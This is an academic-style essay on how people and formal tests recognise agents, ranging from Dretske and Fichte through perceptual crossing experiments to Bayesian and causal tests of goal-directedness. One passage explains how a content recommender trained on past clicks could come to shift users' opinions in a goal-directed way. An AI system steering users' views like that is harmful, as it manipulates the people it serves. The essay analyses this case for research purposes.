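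Fred Dretske's account is less ambitious. One can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing its heat, and Dretske thinks that one can likewise see that Tom is angry without seeing his anger. This depends on whether, in the circumstances, Tom would look the way he does only if he was angry. Tom's wife may therefore be able to see that he is angry when a stranger can't.

The same test works for the door. In a sheltered hallway on a still day, the door wouldn't press like that unless somebody was pushing it, so on Dretske's account the person could feel that somebody was there. In a gale, they would feel the same pressure but wouldn't know that somebody was there. The second step of the agent-free argument is that any pattern could come from an agent or from something else. That is true of pressure on doors in general, but if Dretske is right, it doesn't prevent anyone in the sheltered hallway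 from knowing that an agent is outside.

Dretske also holds that I can know that Tom is angry but can't know that he is a thinking and feeling being, which, on this view, I take for granted. Quassim Cassam, among others, argues that we can know both. If Dretske's view also holds for agency, people know many particular things about what others are trying to do, but this knowledge rests on a presupposition that others are agents, which they don't know. The third step of the agent-free argument, that a foundation should assume only what can be known, would then exclude an assumption on which much knowledge depends.

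Stanley Cavell goes further and denies that our basic relation to other people is one of knowledge. On Cavell's view, we acknowledge others through how we respond to them, and the sceptic mistakes a real worry about acknowledgement for a lack of evidence. For example, someone who says "come in" to a visitor has already treated the visitor as a person. This describes how people live with one another, but it doesn't help us decide whether there is someone to respond to.

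### Can one start from oneself?

Mill assumes that I can learn what pain is from my own pain and only afterwards ask who else has it. Malcolm called this the most fundamental error of the argument from analogy, in an address that Matthews (1998) recalls forty years later. He was criticizing both the classical argument about bodies and a version by H. H. Price (not Huw Price), which compares my language with the noises and signs that others produce.

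Wittgenstein argued that if I gave "pain" its meaning by attending to something only I could observe, nobody could correct my use of the word. Whatever seemed right to me would be right, so there would be no such thing as using the word correctly. It also wouldn't help to say that other people have the same thing I have. Wittgenstein compared this to explaining "it is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock.

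P. F. Strawson argued more generally in 1959 that people can ascribe experiences to themselves only if they are also prepared to ascribe them to others. To call a pain mine is to distinguish it from pains that are somebody else's. If so, nobody can begin with only their own mental states and later wonder whether other people have any, because they would need the idea of other people's experiences from the start.

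The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Wittgenstein's own ideas to reject this objection. When I am in pain, I don't first notice a pain and then work out that it is mine. The word "I" in "I am in pain" doesn't pick me out from a group, and Wittgenstein compared saying the sentence to moaning. I need criteria to say that you are in pain, but not to say that I am. So I can start from my own pain without already assuming that other people have pains.

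Even if Strawson is right, his argument shows only that I must understand what it would be for others to have experiences, not that anyone else has them. Some of his followers think it proves more, because if behaviour is part of the concept of a mind, there is no gap between the two for a sceptic to exploit.

The Wittgensteinian reply and Strawson's objection are both weaker when the dispute is about agency. Unlike a moan, "I am keeping the door shut" can be false, for example if damp has swollen the wood and the door is stuck, and the speaker may need evidence to find out. It also distinguishes the speaker from other things that might be keeping the door shut. Strawson's objection is weaker because a push that isn't mine may be nobody's, while any pain must be somebody's. It seems that a child could learn to separate what it does from what merely happens without ever thinking of another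 agent. The agent-free view starts from only this division between what one can and can't control.

### A check and a summons

Johann Gottlieb Fichte denied that this division is enough. In *Foundations of Natural Right According to the Principles of the Wissenschaftslehre* (1796), he argued that nobody can think of themselves as acting freely in the world without thinking that other free beings do so too. His argument begins with a regress. To be aware of myself as acting, I must already have grasped some object to act on. But to grasp an object, I must already be aware of myself as acting, because I understand the object as something that limits what I do. Each moment of self-awareness therefore requires an earlier one, so there could never have been a first.

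Fichte's solution is that I first grasp a call to act freely, which he names a summons (*Aufforderung*). It comes from outside me, as an object does, but it presents me with my own ability to act. Altman (2018), in *Fichte's Practical Response to the Problem of Other Minds*, gives the example of someone who asks me to stop hurting him. I have to decide whether to stop, and I use my freedom either way.

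Fichte then argues that the summons must come from a free and rational being. A summons is meant to get someone to act freely, and it would be pointless unless the person addressed could understand it. Whatever issues it must therefore have the concepts of reason and freedom, which only a free and rational being could have.

Fichte argues that an effect must have a rational cause if its only possible purpose is to make somebody know something. A storm doesn't meet this test just because people say that nature teaches us lessons, since they don't mean that its only purpose is to teach. The test is stricter than Berkeley's, which took the order in nature as a sign of a mind. Fichte objects that any event will seem orderly to an intelligent enough observer, who may be supplying the order.

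Fichte explains belief in objects differently. According to *Check and Summons (Anstoß and Aufforderung)*, he thinks I come to believe in an object because something checks my activity. He calls this *Anstoß*, a check or affront. At the door, the pressure is a check and the voice saying "excuse me" is a summons. The two ideas overlap, since Fichte also describes the summons as an external check, but one that leaves me fully free to decide what to do.

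The agent-free view treats both the pressure and the voice as things the person can't control. Garrabrant's matrix of options and environments shows what this leaves out. If the door jams, the person loses the option of opening it, and a row disappears from the matrix. Every row remains if someone asks to come in, but staying in one's chair becomes a refusal. A modeller could add this to the description of each possible world, but the description would have to include somebody asking.

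In *History of Modern Ethics*, Darwall asks why only another will could check mine in this way. A thirsty runner tempted by a syrupy drink may decide to wait a few minutes for a better one, and so correct a desire without anyone else's help. Darwall answers on Fichte's behalf that the runner's reason for waiting still comes from the runner's own desires. When another person makes a demand of me, I become aware of a reason that doesn't depend on what I want, and of my freedom to act on it.

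This answer limits Fichte's argument to beings who give and understand reasons, and many agents do neither. A cat scratching at the door is steering towards the kitchen, but the scratching may have no purpose except to get the door open, so it fails Fichte's test. A neighbour in headphones who silently leans on the door also fails. The person would experience both as a check, even though both are agents.

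The regress also raises a problem about the first human beings, because if everyone needs a summons to become aware of their freedom, somebody must have summoned them. Fichte accepts this and says that a spirit took care of them. *The Second Person in Fichte and Levinas* (Morgan and Ware, 2020) discusses a different criticism. Fichte needs an object that is both outside me and identical with my own activity, and one might protest that he has created such an object rather than discovered it. Morgan and Ware find a related worry in Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that in Fichte's system the other person is a product of my own thinking.

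A recorded "excuse me" sounds like a summons even if nobody is there, and wind in a letterbox might too. In a passage that Altman quotes, Fichte concedes that experience can show us only effects that "resemble the effects of rational causes". Altman nevertheless thinks that the summons establishes that another subject exists, because I couldn't be conscious of myself without one. On this reading, Fichte can answer the thick doubt, but not the doubt about whether a particular voice belongs to anyone.

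*Check and Summons* argues that Fichte doesn't answer the thick doubt either. On its reading, he wanted to explain why people are convinced that there are objects and other minds, not to prove that these convictions are true. His explanation refers only to states and activities of the self. In the case of other minds, reason makes a demand on itself, and I picture this demand as an appeal from someone outside me. Some of Fichte's remarks fit this reading, such as his comment that by "the reality of the world" he means the world for us, that is, for all finite reason.

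This reading gives no particular support to the agent-free view. It implies that hearing a summons doesn't prove there is anyone there, but also that meeting a check doesn't prove there is an object. If we should leave the neighbour out of a basic theory because Fichte only explains why we believe in other people, we should leave out the door too, because he only explains why we believe in objects.

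## How people recognise another agent from its responses

Fichte's summons is a call that its hearer can understand, but people can recognise one another from much less. Psychologists have tested this by reducing an encounter to a touch that is either on or off, which is close to the situation the agent-free argument describes.

### Two people on a line

The best-known of these tests is the perceptual crossing experiment, which Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) reported in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*. Two blindfolded people sit in separate rooms, and each uses a computer mouse to move a marker, called an avatar, along a virtual line. The line is 600 pixels long, with its ends joined in a loop. Whenever an avatar overlaps with something, the person moving it feels small pins press against a finger of their free hand.

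Suppose the two people are Alice and Bob. Alice can come across three things, all four pixels wide:

- Bob's avatar. When the two avatars overlap, both people feel a touch.
- A fixed object, which only Alice can feel.
- A lure, which stays exactly 50 pixels from Bob's avatar and so copies all his movements. When Alice touches it, she feels something but Bob doesn't.

Bob can come across Alice's avatar, a lure that copies her, and a fixed object of his own. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares a meeting of the avatars to two people looking each other in the eye. It compares touching the lure to looking at someone who is looking away.

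Every touch feels the same. The participants knew that they would meet a fixed object, a moving object and their partner, but not that the moving object copied their partner. They had to click whenever they thought they had met the partner. Ten pairs took part. Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, sort the clicks by what the person had touched in the two seconds before:

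| | Partner | Lure | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Share of touches | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Clicks relative to touches | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

The last row is the share of clicks divided by the share of touches. We can use it to compare how readily people clicked after each kind of touch, though it isn't a probability. People were about four times as likely to click after touching something that moved as after touching the fixed object, but no more likely to click after touching their partner than after touching the lure.

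People clicked on their partner nearly three times as often as on the lure, and this ratio has two factors:

$$\frac{66}{23} \approx \frac{52}{15} \times \frac{1.26}{1.51} \approx 3.5 \times 0.83 \approx 2.9$$

The first factor is the ratio of touches on the partner to touches on the lure, and the second is the same ratio for clicks per touch. People clicked on the partner more only because they touched it more often. The second factor is slightly below 1, so if they had touched both equally often, they would have clicked on the lure a little more.

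### Turning back

Alice touched Bob more often than his lure because people who feel something go back over the spot to check. If Alice and Bob cross, both feel it and turn back, so they cross again, and this can go on for some time. If Alice crosses the lure, she turns back, but Bob has felt nothing, so he carries on and the lure moves with him.

The fixed object is always there when Alice returns, but she soon learns exactly where it is. Lenay and Stewart conclude that people click on something that stays around but that they can't locate in one exact place. This is usually, but not always, their partner. If Bob went back and forth over his own fixed object while Alice happened to be 50 pixels away, his lure would go back and forth over her, and she would probably click on it.

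Some critics doubted that this counts as recognising anyone. As Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) explain in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, the partners spent so much time together that clicks at random moments would have had much the same result. The figures support the critics on telling the partner from the lure, which random clicks would have done at least as well as the participants did. But people did recognise the fixed object, since only 11 per cent of their clicks followed touches of it, compared with about a third for random clicks.

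The experiment bears on step 2 of the agent-free argument, that any pattern could come from an agent or from something else. Bob and his lure move in exactly the same way, so to tell from a record which of them Alice had met, we would also need to know when she touched it. Bob tends to turn round when she touches him but not when she touches the lure. So a pattern can be better evidence for one source than for the other, even when the interface carries only one bit at a time. Alice doesn't fully control Bob or the lure, but she has some influence over Bob when she touches him.

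However, Bob was also making the lure's movements, so they came from an agent too. The experiment tests only whether people can find an agent that responds to them. A neighbour in headphones who pushes at the door is more like the lure than like Bob's avatar, because the neighbour is an agent but isn't responding to the person on the other side.

Lenay and Stewart also tested whether individuals could learn to use the difference. They replaced the touches with three sounds (a car horn, a lorry horn and a bicycle bell), one for each thing a person could meet, and asked 20 people to work out which sound belonged to which. The participants matched all three correctly in 60 of 80 sessions. Froese and colleagues object that a participant could do this by noticing which of the two moving things turned up more often. The objection is fair if the question is whether people feel the other's presence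 during the contact itself. But noticing how often each thing turns up is still a way of learning from the partner's responses, and probably a common one outside the laboratory, where different things usually look or sound different.

### Partners who help each other

Froese and colleagues thought that people might recognise each other better if they were trying to cooperate. They repeated the original experiment with 17 pairs and told each pair that they were a team. In each one-minute trial, each player could click once. The team won a point if the click was on the partner and lost a point if it wasn't. Nobody learned the scores until the study ended.

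This time the players did distinguish their partner from the lure. The probability that a single contact led to a click was 1.17 per cent for the partner, 0.65 per cent for the lure and 0.20 per cent for the fixed object. The players made 338 clicks on the partner and 33 on the lure, and the same two factors as before give

$$\frac{338}{33} \approx \frac{28{,}996}{5{,}046} \times \frac{1.17}{0.65} \approx 5.7 \times 1.8 \approx 10.$$

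The larger factor is still how often the partners met, but the players' own judgement now helped as well.

The successful pairs often took turns, with one player moving while the other kept still. Froese and colleagues scored this turn-taking from 0 to 1 over the ten seconds before each click. The average was 0.23 when both players clicked correctly, 0.14 when only one did, and 0.11 before wrong clicks. A player who stops moving and still feels a touch knows that something else is moving. If the touches stop whenever the player starts again, the other thing is probably responding.

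After each trial, the players rated how clearly they had experienced their partner at the moment they clicked, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (clear experience). The average was 3.11 when both players were right, 2.75 when only the player giving the rating was right, and 2.89 for wrong clicks. One player clicked correctly all eleven times but reported no experience of the partner each time, so it seems people can recognise a partner without feeling that anyone is there.

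People can also feel that they have found another person when they have not. In *The Feeling Is Mutual*, Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020) repeated the cooperative version with ten new pairs. Players reported a clear or almost clear experience of their partner for 76 per cent of clicks when both were right, 45 per cent of correct clicks when the partner had missed, and 56 per cent of wrong clicks. On average, the partner's presence grew clearer over roughly the first five trials, but there was no compelling evidence that clicks became more accurate. Even if people sometimes perceive another mind directly, as McDowell thinks, the feeling of doing so is a poor guide to whether they have.

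In both studies, Froese and his co-authors draw a bolder conclusion, that the interaction is part of the experience of another person and doesn't merely cause it. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, in which good turn-taking gives both players better evidence at the same time, so both are more likely to be right and to feel that they have met someone.

The main findings have been consistent across studies of adults from different cultures, adolescents and autistic adults, according to *An open-source perceptual crossing device for investigating brain dynamics during human interaction* (Estelle, Uhlig and colleagues, 2024). In *Dancing together in virtual space*, Wagemann, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2025) asked 54 participants to describe their trials in their own words. One wrote that contact with the partner was "like leading and being led at the same time".

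### Live people and recordings

The lure copies a partner who is busy elsewhere on the line. A recording is a harder test, because it can repeat the movements of someone who was responding to another person. In *A Minimal Turing Test*, Barone, Bedia and Gomila (2020) had 70 students move along a similar line, with sounds instead of touches. In each 30-second round, a student met a live person, a recording of a person from an earlier successful encounter, or a program that moved steadily back and forth. The student then had to answer "person" or "machine".

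The students played three blocks of rounds, and in the second they could also see the avatars. They took the recording for a person in 68, 72 and 60 per cent of rounds in the three blocks, and the live person in 59, 70 and 56 per cent. They were much better at recognising the program, especially when they could see it. When Barone and colleagues asked how they had decided, only 11 per cent of the answers relied on whether the other had responded to them. Most students seem to have judged by whether the movements were regular, and answered "machine" if they were.

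Nothing was steering towards the students during the rounds with the recording, and they usually didn't notice. Arguably they weren't wrong about the recording, since a person had made those movements, and the two possible answers may have encouraged them to look for something mechanical. Barone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which only four pairs out of ten learned to distinguish a live partner from a recording, by taking turns and signalling, and only after tens of trials.

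The idea for these experiments came from research on infants. Barone and colleagues describe how psychologists put mothers and their two- to three-month-old babies in separate rooms, where they could see each other on screens. When the researchers replaced the live video with a recording of the mother from earlier in the session, the babies looked puzzled and upset and made less eye contact. The mother's expressions were the same, but they no longer fitted what the baby was doing. This suggests that very young babies are sensitive to whether someone is responding to them. But the recording always had to come after the live session, so some of the babies may have been getting tired.

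### Faceless objects and moving shapes

If people recognise agents by their responses, they ought to mistake some responsive objects for agents. In 1998 Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey showed twelve-month-old infants an unfamiliar furry object. For some infants, it beeped and flashed when they babbled or moved. For others, it beeped and flashed at times unrelated to what they did. The object then turned towards one side of the room. Infants tended to look the same way, as they would follow a person's gaze, if the object had a face or had responded to them, but not if it had no face and hadn't responded.

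The object had no face or eyes, so its responses seem to have been enough for the infants to treat it as if it could see. But they could have followed its turn without believing it was an agent. They may only have learned that something interesting happens around a thing that responds.

Adults can see agents even in things that don't respond to them. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others wrote about living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from one another.

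The students who watched Heider and Simmel's film couldn't affect the shapes, but the shapes appeared to affect one another. One triangle moved off when the other came near, and the other followed. As a test of recognising agents, this is a clear false positive, because no shape was steering itself. The students may not have been mistaken, though, since someone can call a triangle angry when telling the film's story without believing that it feels anger. The movements also did come from agents, because Heider and Simmel had chosen them all.

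### Machines that respond

A recording or film fails to pass as another agent if the other person tests it, but a machine that responds is harder to detect. In *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents*, Knorr, Bremer and colleagues (2025) had people play a mirror game in virtual reality, where two players copy each other's arm movements. Both players had the same kind of virtual body. In half the trials, the partner was a program that the researchers had trained on recordings of human movement. One part of the program followed the other player's movements, and another part produced movements of its own.

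Participants mistook the program for a human in about 27 per cent of trials, and a human for the program in about 26 per cent. If the two had been indistinguishable, both figures would have been around 50 per cent. The program moved more slowly than people did and followed them with a longer delay, weaknesses that a better program might not have.

On the line, a machine would only have to turn back whenever it felt a touch, and Alice would keep meeting it much as she keeps meeting Bob. Froese and colleagues note that simulations with artificial agents support this explanation of the original result. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) proposes drives that could make simulated agents on the same line prefer to interact with each other, without being told that they have met another agent.

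So step 2 still holds in the weak sense that no response proves a person is there. If Alice clicks on the machine, she is wrong that it is a person, but she may still have found an agent. A machine that turns back after each touch might be steering towards contact with her, which would make it an agent, or it might just be reversing, as a toy car does when it hits a wall. She could test this by moving away and waiting to see whether it searches for her.

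## Formal tests for whether a system is an agent

To decide whether the machine on the line is looking for her, Alice needs a rule for interpreting what it does. Researchers have proposed several rules and proved some limits on what such rules can achieve. Most of this work starts from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### The intentional stance

Dennett describes different strategies for predicting what something will do. When we take the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. When we take the intentional stance, we treat it "as if it were a rational agent" and work out what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us predict it.

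If the person inside knows that the neighbour has lost their keys, they can predict that the neighbour will try the back window next. To predict this from the physical stance, they would have to follow every nerve and muscle in the neighbour's body. They can predict the wind well with a weather forecast, but not with a theory about what the wind wants.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A program that plays the board game Go is much easier to describe by saying "it wants to win", even if it reacts to each position without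 searching ahead, because a mechanical description would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is at least good evidence that it really is an agent. This won't persuade a critic who rejects the criterion and sees talk of goals as a useful shortcut for describing a program that is really just a mechanism. Dennett's later essay "Real Patterns" discusses whether such descriptions pick out something objective. People on both sides can still ask whether ascribing goals to a system predicts its behavior better than a mechanical rule does.

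### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues answer that question with Bayes' rule. They compare a family of goal-seeking explanations, which they call agents, with a family of mechanical ones, which they call devices. A device is a rule that gives the probability of each next action from what the system has received and done so far. An agent is a goal together with a rate of error. Each family has many members with different starting weights, and its prediction is the weighted average of theirs. If *M_g* and *M_d* are the probabilities that the agent family and the device family gave to the observed actions, and both families start with a probability of one half, then

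$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Suppose that a small robot stands on a grid with food ten squares to the east, and that it moves east ten times. If it were moving at random, each move would have had a probability of 0.25. If it were seeking the food and made the best move nine times in ten, each would have had a probability of 0.9. The ten moves together favour the goal-seeker by

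$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.25}\right)^{10} \approx 365{,}600 \text{ to } 1.$$

However, the rule "always go east" predicts every move with probability 1. The ten moves are therefore (1/0.9)¹⁰, or nearly 3, times as probable under this rule as under the goal-seeking model, and each further move east would increase that ratio.

Now someone moves the food to the north, and the robot turns north. This would be impossible under the rule "always go east", so the rule is refuted. Even if we loosen the rule so that the robot goes east with probability 0.97 and in each other direction with probability 0.01, the first move north favors the goal-seeking hypothesis by about 43 to 1.

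But the rule "go towards the smell of food" would have predicted all eleven moves. We could test that rule by putting a wall between the robot and the food. A robot that only follows the smell would get stuck, while one that plans would go round. If the robot goes round, a longer rule could predict that too. Some mechanical rule will always fit, so the result depends on how much weight we gave such rules before the robot moved.

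Orseau and colleagues' own weights would change the verdict on the first ten moves. Their device family doesn't contain "always go east" as a ready-made favourite. It has to learn what the robot does in each situation, where a situation consists of the robot's last move and whatever is in front of it. After *n* moves east in one situation, it predicts another with a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 4). The agent family has four possible goals and learns how often the robot makes the best move. After *n* best moves in a row, it predicts another with a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If all ten moves happen in the same situation and only one of the four goals lies to the east, then

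$$M_d = \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot \tfrac{2}{5} \cdot \tfrac{3}{6} \cdots \tfrac{10}{13} = \tfrac{1}{286}, \qquad M_g \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdots \tfrac{10}{11}\right) = \tfrac{1}{44}.$$

The goal-seeking explanation now wins by 6.5 to 1, although the robot has done nothing different.

Orseau and colleagues tried their test on paths that they had chosen for a triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report:

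| Path | Verdict | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path is better evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach and few mechanical rules would have led there. The random path shows that a system can be classified as a "device" by default, because the test has to choose one of the two families even when, as here, neither predicts the path well.

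On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for a different one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals, the odds were about 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle was an agent. Without that allowance, the odds would have been about a trillion to 1 that it was a device. The test could then also misclassify a person as a device if they turned back because they had forgotten something.

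There may also be a limit to the odds in favour of the agent family. Suppose the devices include every possible computer program, with more weight on shorter ones. One of these programs takes a goal, works out the best action and performs it. Every agent is then also a device, with a description that is longer by the fixed length of that program. If the program is 100 bits long, the odds in favour of the agent explanation can never exceed about 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. That is far more than anyone needs in practice, but it means the difference between the families lies in how we describe a system. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this effect by also penalising programs that take a long time to run.

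### What behaviour leaves open

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask which systems an observer could consistently treat as agents. Their observer can't see inside the system but knows how it would respond to any series of inputs. The observer tries to find an imaginary environment, with a signal for success, in which the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance of at least one success. This environment represents the goals and beliefs the observer attributes to the system, so it need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

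Every system passes this test, because we can imagine an environment in which success is impossible and any behaviour is therefore as good as any other. If a system never acts at random, whether it is a rock or a person, we can also interpret it more specifically. We can imagine an environment in which the system can no longer succeed once it does anything other than what it actually does, which makes its actual behaviour the only best one.

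McGregor and colleagues prove that the only systems with such a unique fit are the ones that don't act at random. Suppose the neighbour tosses a coin to choose between the door and the window. This can be the best policy only if the two are equally good, and then always choosing the door would be just as good. Poor memory can change this, since a driver who can't remember whether they have already passed an exit may do best by turning off at random.

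Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate in this framework. Suppose the neighbour only wants someone to hear at least one knock, and can't tell whether anyone heard the first. If someone did, what the neighbour does next makes no difference, so they should act as though nobody did and knock again. An observer could take the second knock to mean that the neighbour believes nobody heard the first, even if the neighbour thinks somebody probably did.

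McGregor and colleagues describe their result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for recognising agents by their behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the companion paper, contains the proofs and contrasts this approach with Orseau and colleagues' test. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework provides no way to tell which readings are better than others, and that we would learn little from a theory on which a system simply wants to do whatever it does. The theorem shows that fitting some goal isn't enough to make something an agent, but a test can still succeed if it also has a way to rank the goals.

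The obvious way to rank them is by simplicity, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this doesn't work either. They were interested in how a machine could learn what people want from what they do, given that people often act against their own interests. They treat a person's behaviour π as the product of a reward function *R*, which describes what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions:

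$$\pi = p(R).$$

An observer sees only the behaviour, π. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, including one that is zero everywhere, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. The robot on the grid may want nothing and have a planner that makes it walk to food under every reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann then define the opposite of a planner, −*p*, as the planner that does for any reward function what *p* would do for its negative. It follows that

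$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

In every situation, a robot that likes food and always makes the best move behaves exactly like a robot that hates food and always makes the worst move, so moving the food or building a wall won't tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. By this measure, the second robot is about as complex as the first, because a programmer needs only two minus signs to turn one into the other. The zero-reward explanation is among the shortest of all. A realistic account of a person would probably be longer, since it would have to include each of their biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and this effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

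These results assume a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic account has the shortest program, and no agreed definition of a reasonable language rules this out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that because people often agree about what others want, they must share assumptions about wants and rationality that they didn't learn from observation.

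The robot that hates food is less of a problem if we only want to know whether the robot is an agent. Both robots steer towards food, so both are agents, and they differ in whether they like where they end up. The zero-reward explanation matters more because it is a mechanical explanation written as if it were about an agent. If it is among the simplest explanations, a preference for simplicity gives us no reason to think that the robot has a goal.

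### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) looks for agents by experiment, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. If the person inside rehung the door to open outwards, a neighbour who noticed would start to pull, while the voice-controlled motor would go on pushing.

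Kenton and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses to go right, then

$$P(\text{cheese}) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and if it chooses to go left, the probability is 0.3.

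The causal graph for this case has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. To each of these three variables, Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism", which is the rule that sets the variable. The mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. An experimenter changes one of the last two at a time, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and checks whether its policy changes too:

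1. The experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten. Going left now yields cheese with a probability of 0.7. If the mouse switches to the left, the experimenter draws an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy.
2. The experimenter puts the cheese back and makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times in four. Left is again the better choice. If the mouse switches, the ice's mechanism gets an arrow to the policy too.
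3. The experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, and varies the ice again. The mouse no longer has a reason to respond, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
4. The experimenter carries the mouse to a square regardless of its choice, and varies the place of the cheese again. If the mouse doesn't respond now, its earlier switches were for the sake of what its choice would bring about.

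The procedure then labels the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as the mouse's goal, and gives the mouse's position neither label. If the mouse always went right, there would be no arrows between the mechanisms, so the procedure would find no agent.

Kenton and colleagues say their test has two advantages over Orseau and colleagues' test. They argue that when a system has only one choice between two options, any description of its behaviour is already very short, so describing it in terms of a goal can't make it much shorter. They also say that a test based only on what a system actually does may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent.

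Their own test classifies some machines in surprising ways. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by this test, though it steers a room towards a temperature. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Similarly, when a program has learned by trial and error and then stopped learning, the test usually counts the training process as an agent but not the finished program.

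The test can also correct mistakes about real systems. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, because they thought it would then have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build such models from past clicks. If people started to react differently to the recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. By the definition above, the recommender would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

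Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right graph, but only under strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to change every mechanism, and the agents must notice each change and respond in the best possible way. A neighbour who kept pushing a door after it was changed to open outwards would fail the test. The procedure also counts a robot and the person it helps as one agent if they have the same goal.

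McGregor and colleagues' theorem also applies when we intervene on the system. A mouse that adapts in all the right ways is still following some rule that covers everything it does during the experiment, and an observer could still say that its only goal was to follow that rule. The experiment can't rule out this description. We reject it because it is contrived.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

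The four tests applied to the mouse give a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that some systems seem more agentic than others. They also note that the modeller has to decide which variables count as mechanisms. If the modeller represents the same mouse without any mechanism variables, Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds no agent.

Their alternative returns to Dennett and measures how much better than chance we can predict a system by assuming that it is pursuing a certain goal. For a single choice between *n* options, with a utility function *U* to represent the goal, the score is

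$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

Here *D* is the choice, and π_β is the behaviour we would expect from a system that pursues *U* with competence β. When β is zero, the system chooses at random, and when β is very large, it always makes the best choice. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", because π_β is as random as it can be for its level of success.

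Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it eight times in ten. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 that the mouse will go towards the cheese, and the mouse's score is 1 − *H*(0.2), or about 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make it 0.19.) A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

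A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's two robots, the two mice differ only by a minus sign. MacDermott and colleagues defend the equal scores by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident, but they suggest giving a negative score to a system that does worse than chance.

They also prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. This prevents the measure from counting a stone as pursuing cheese. But if the bolt on a door always holds, a neighbour who pushes all night also scores zero for trying to get in, because pushing makes no difference to whether the neighbour gets in. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a similar problem about a mouse that searches for cheese in a maze that has none. A good measure should distinguish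 pursuing a goal from being able to reach it.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to make that distinction by measuring a model's abilities on simple subtasks, then checking whether the model uses those abilities in a larger task. A model that fails because it can't do a subtask may still be goal-directed, while one that has the abilities but doesn't use them is less so. We could judge the neighbour the same way if we knew what they were able to do. If they knew the back window was open and kept pushing at the bolted door, we might doubt that they wanted to get in.

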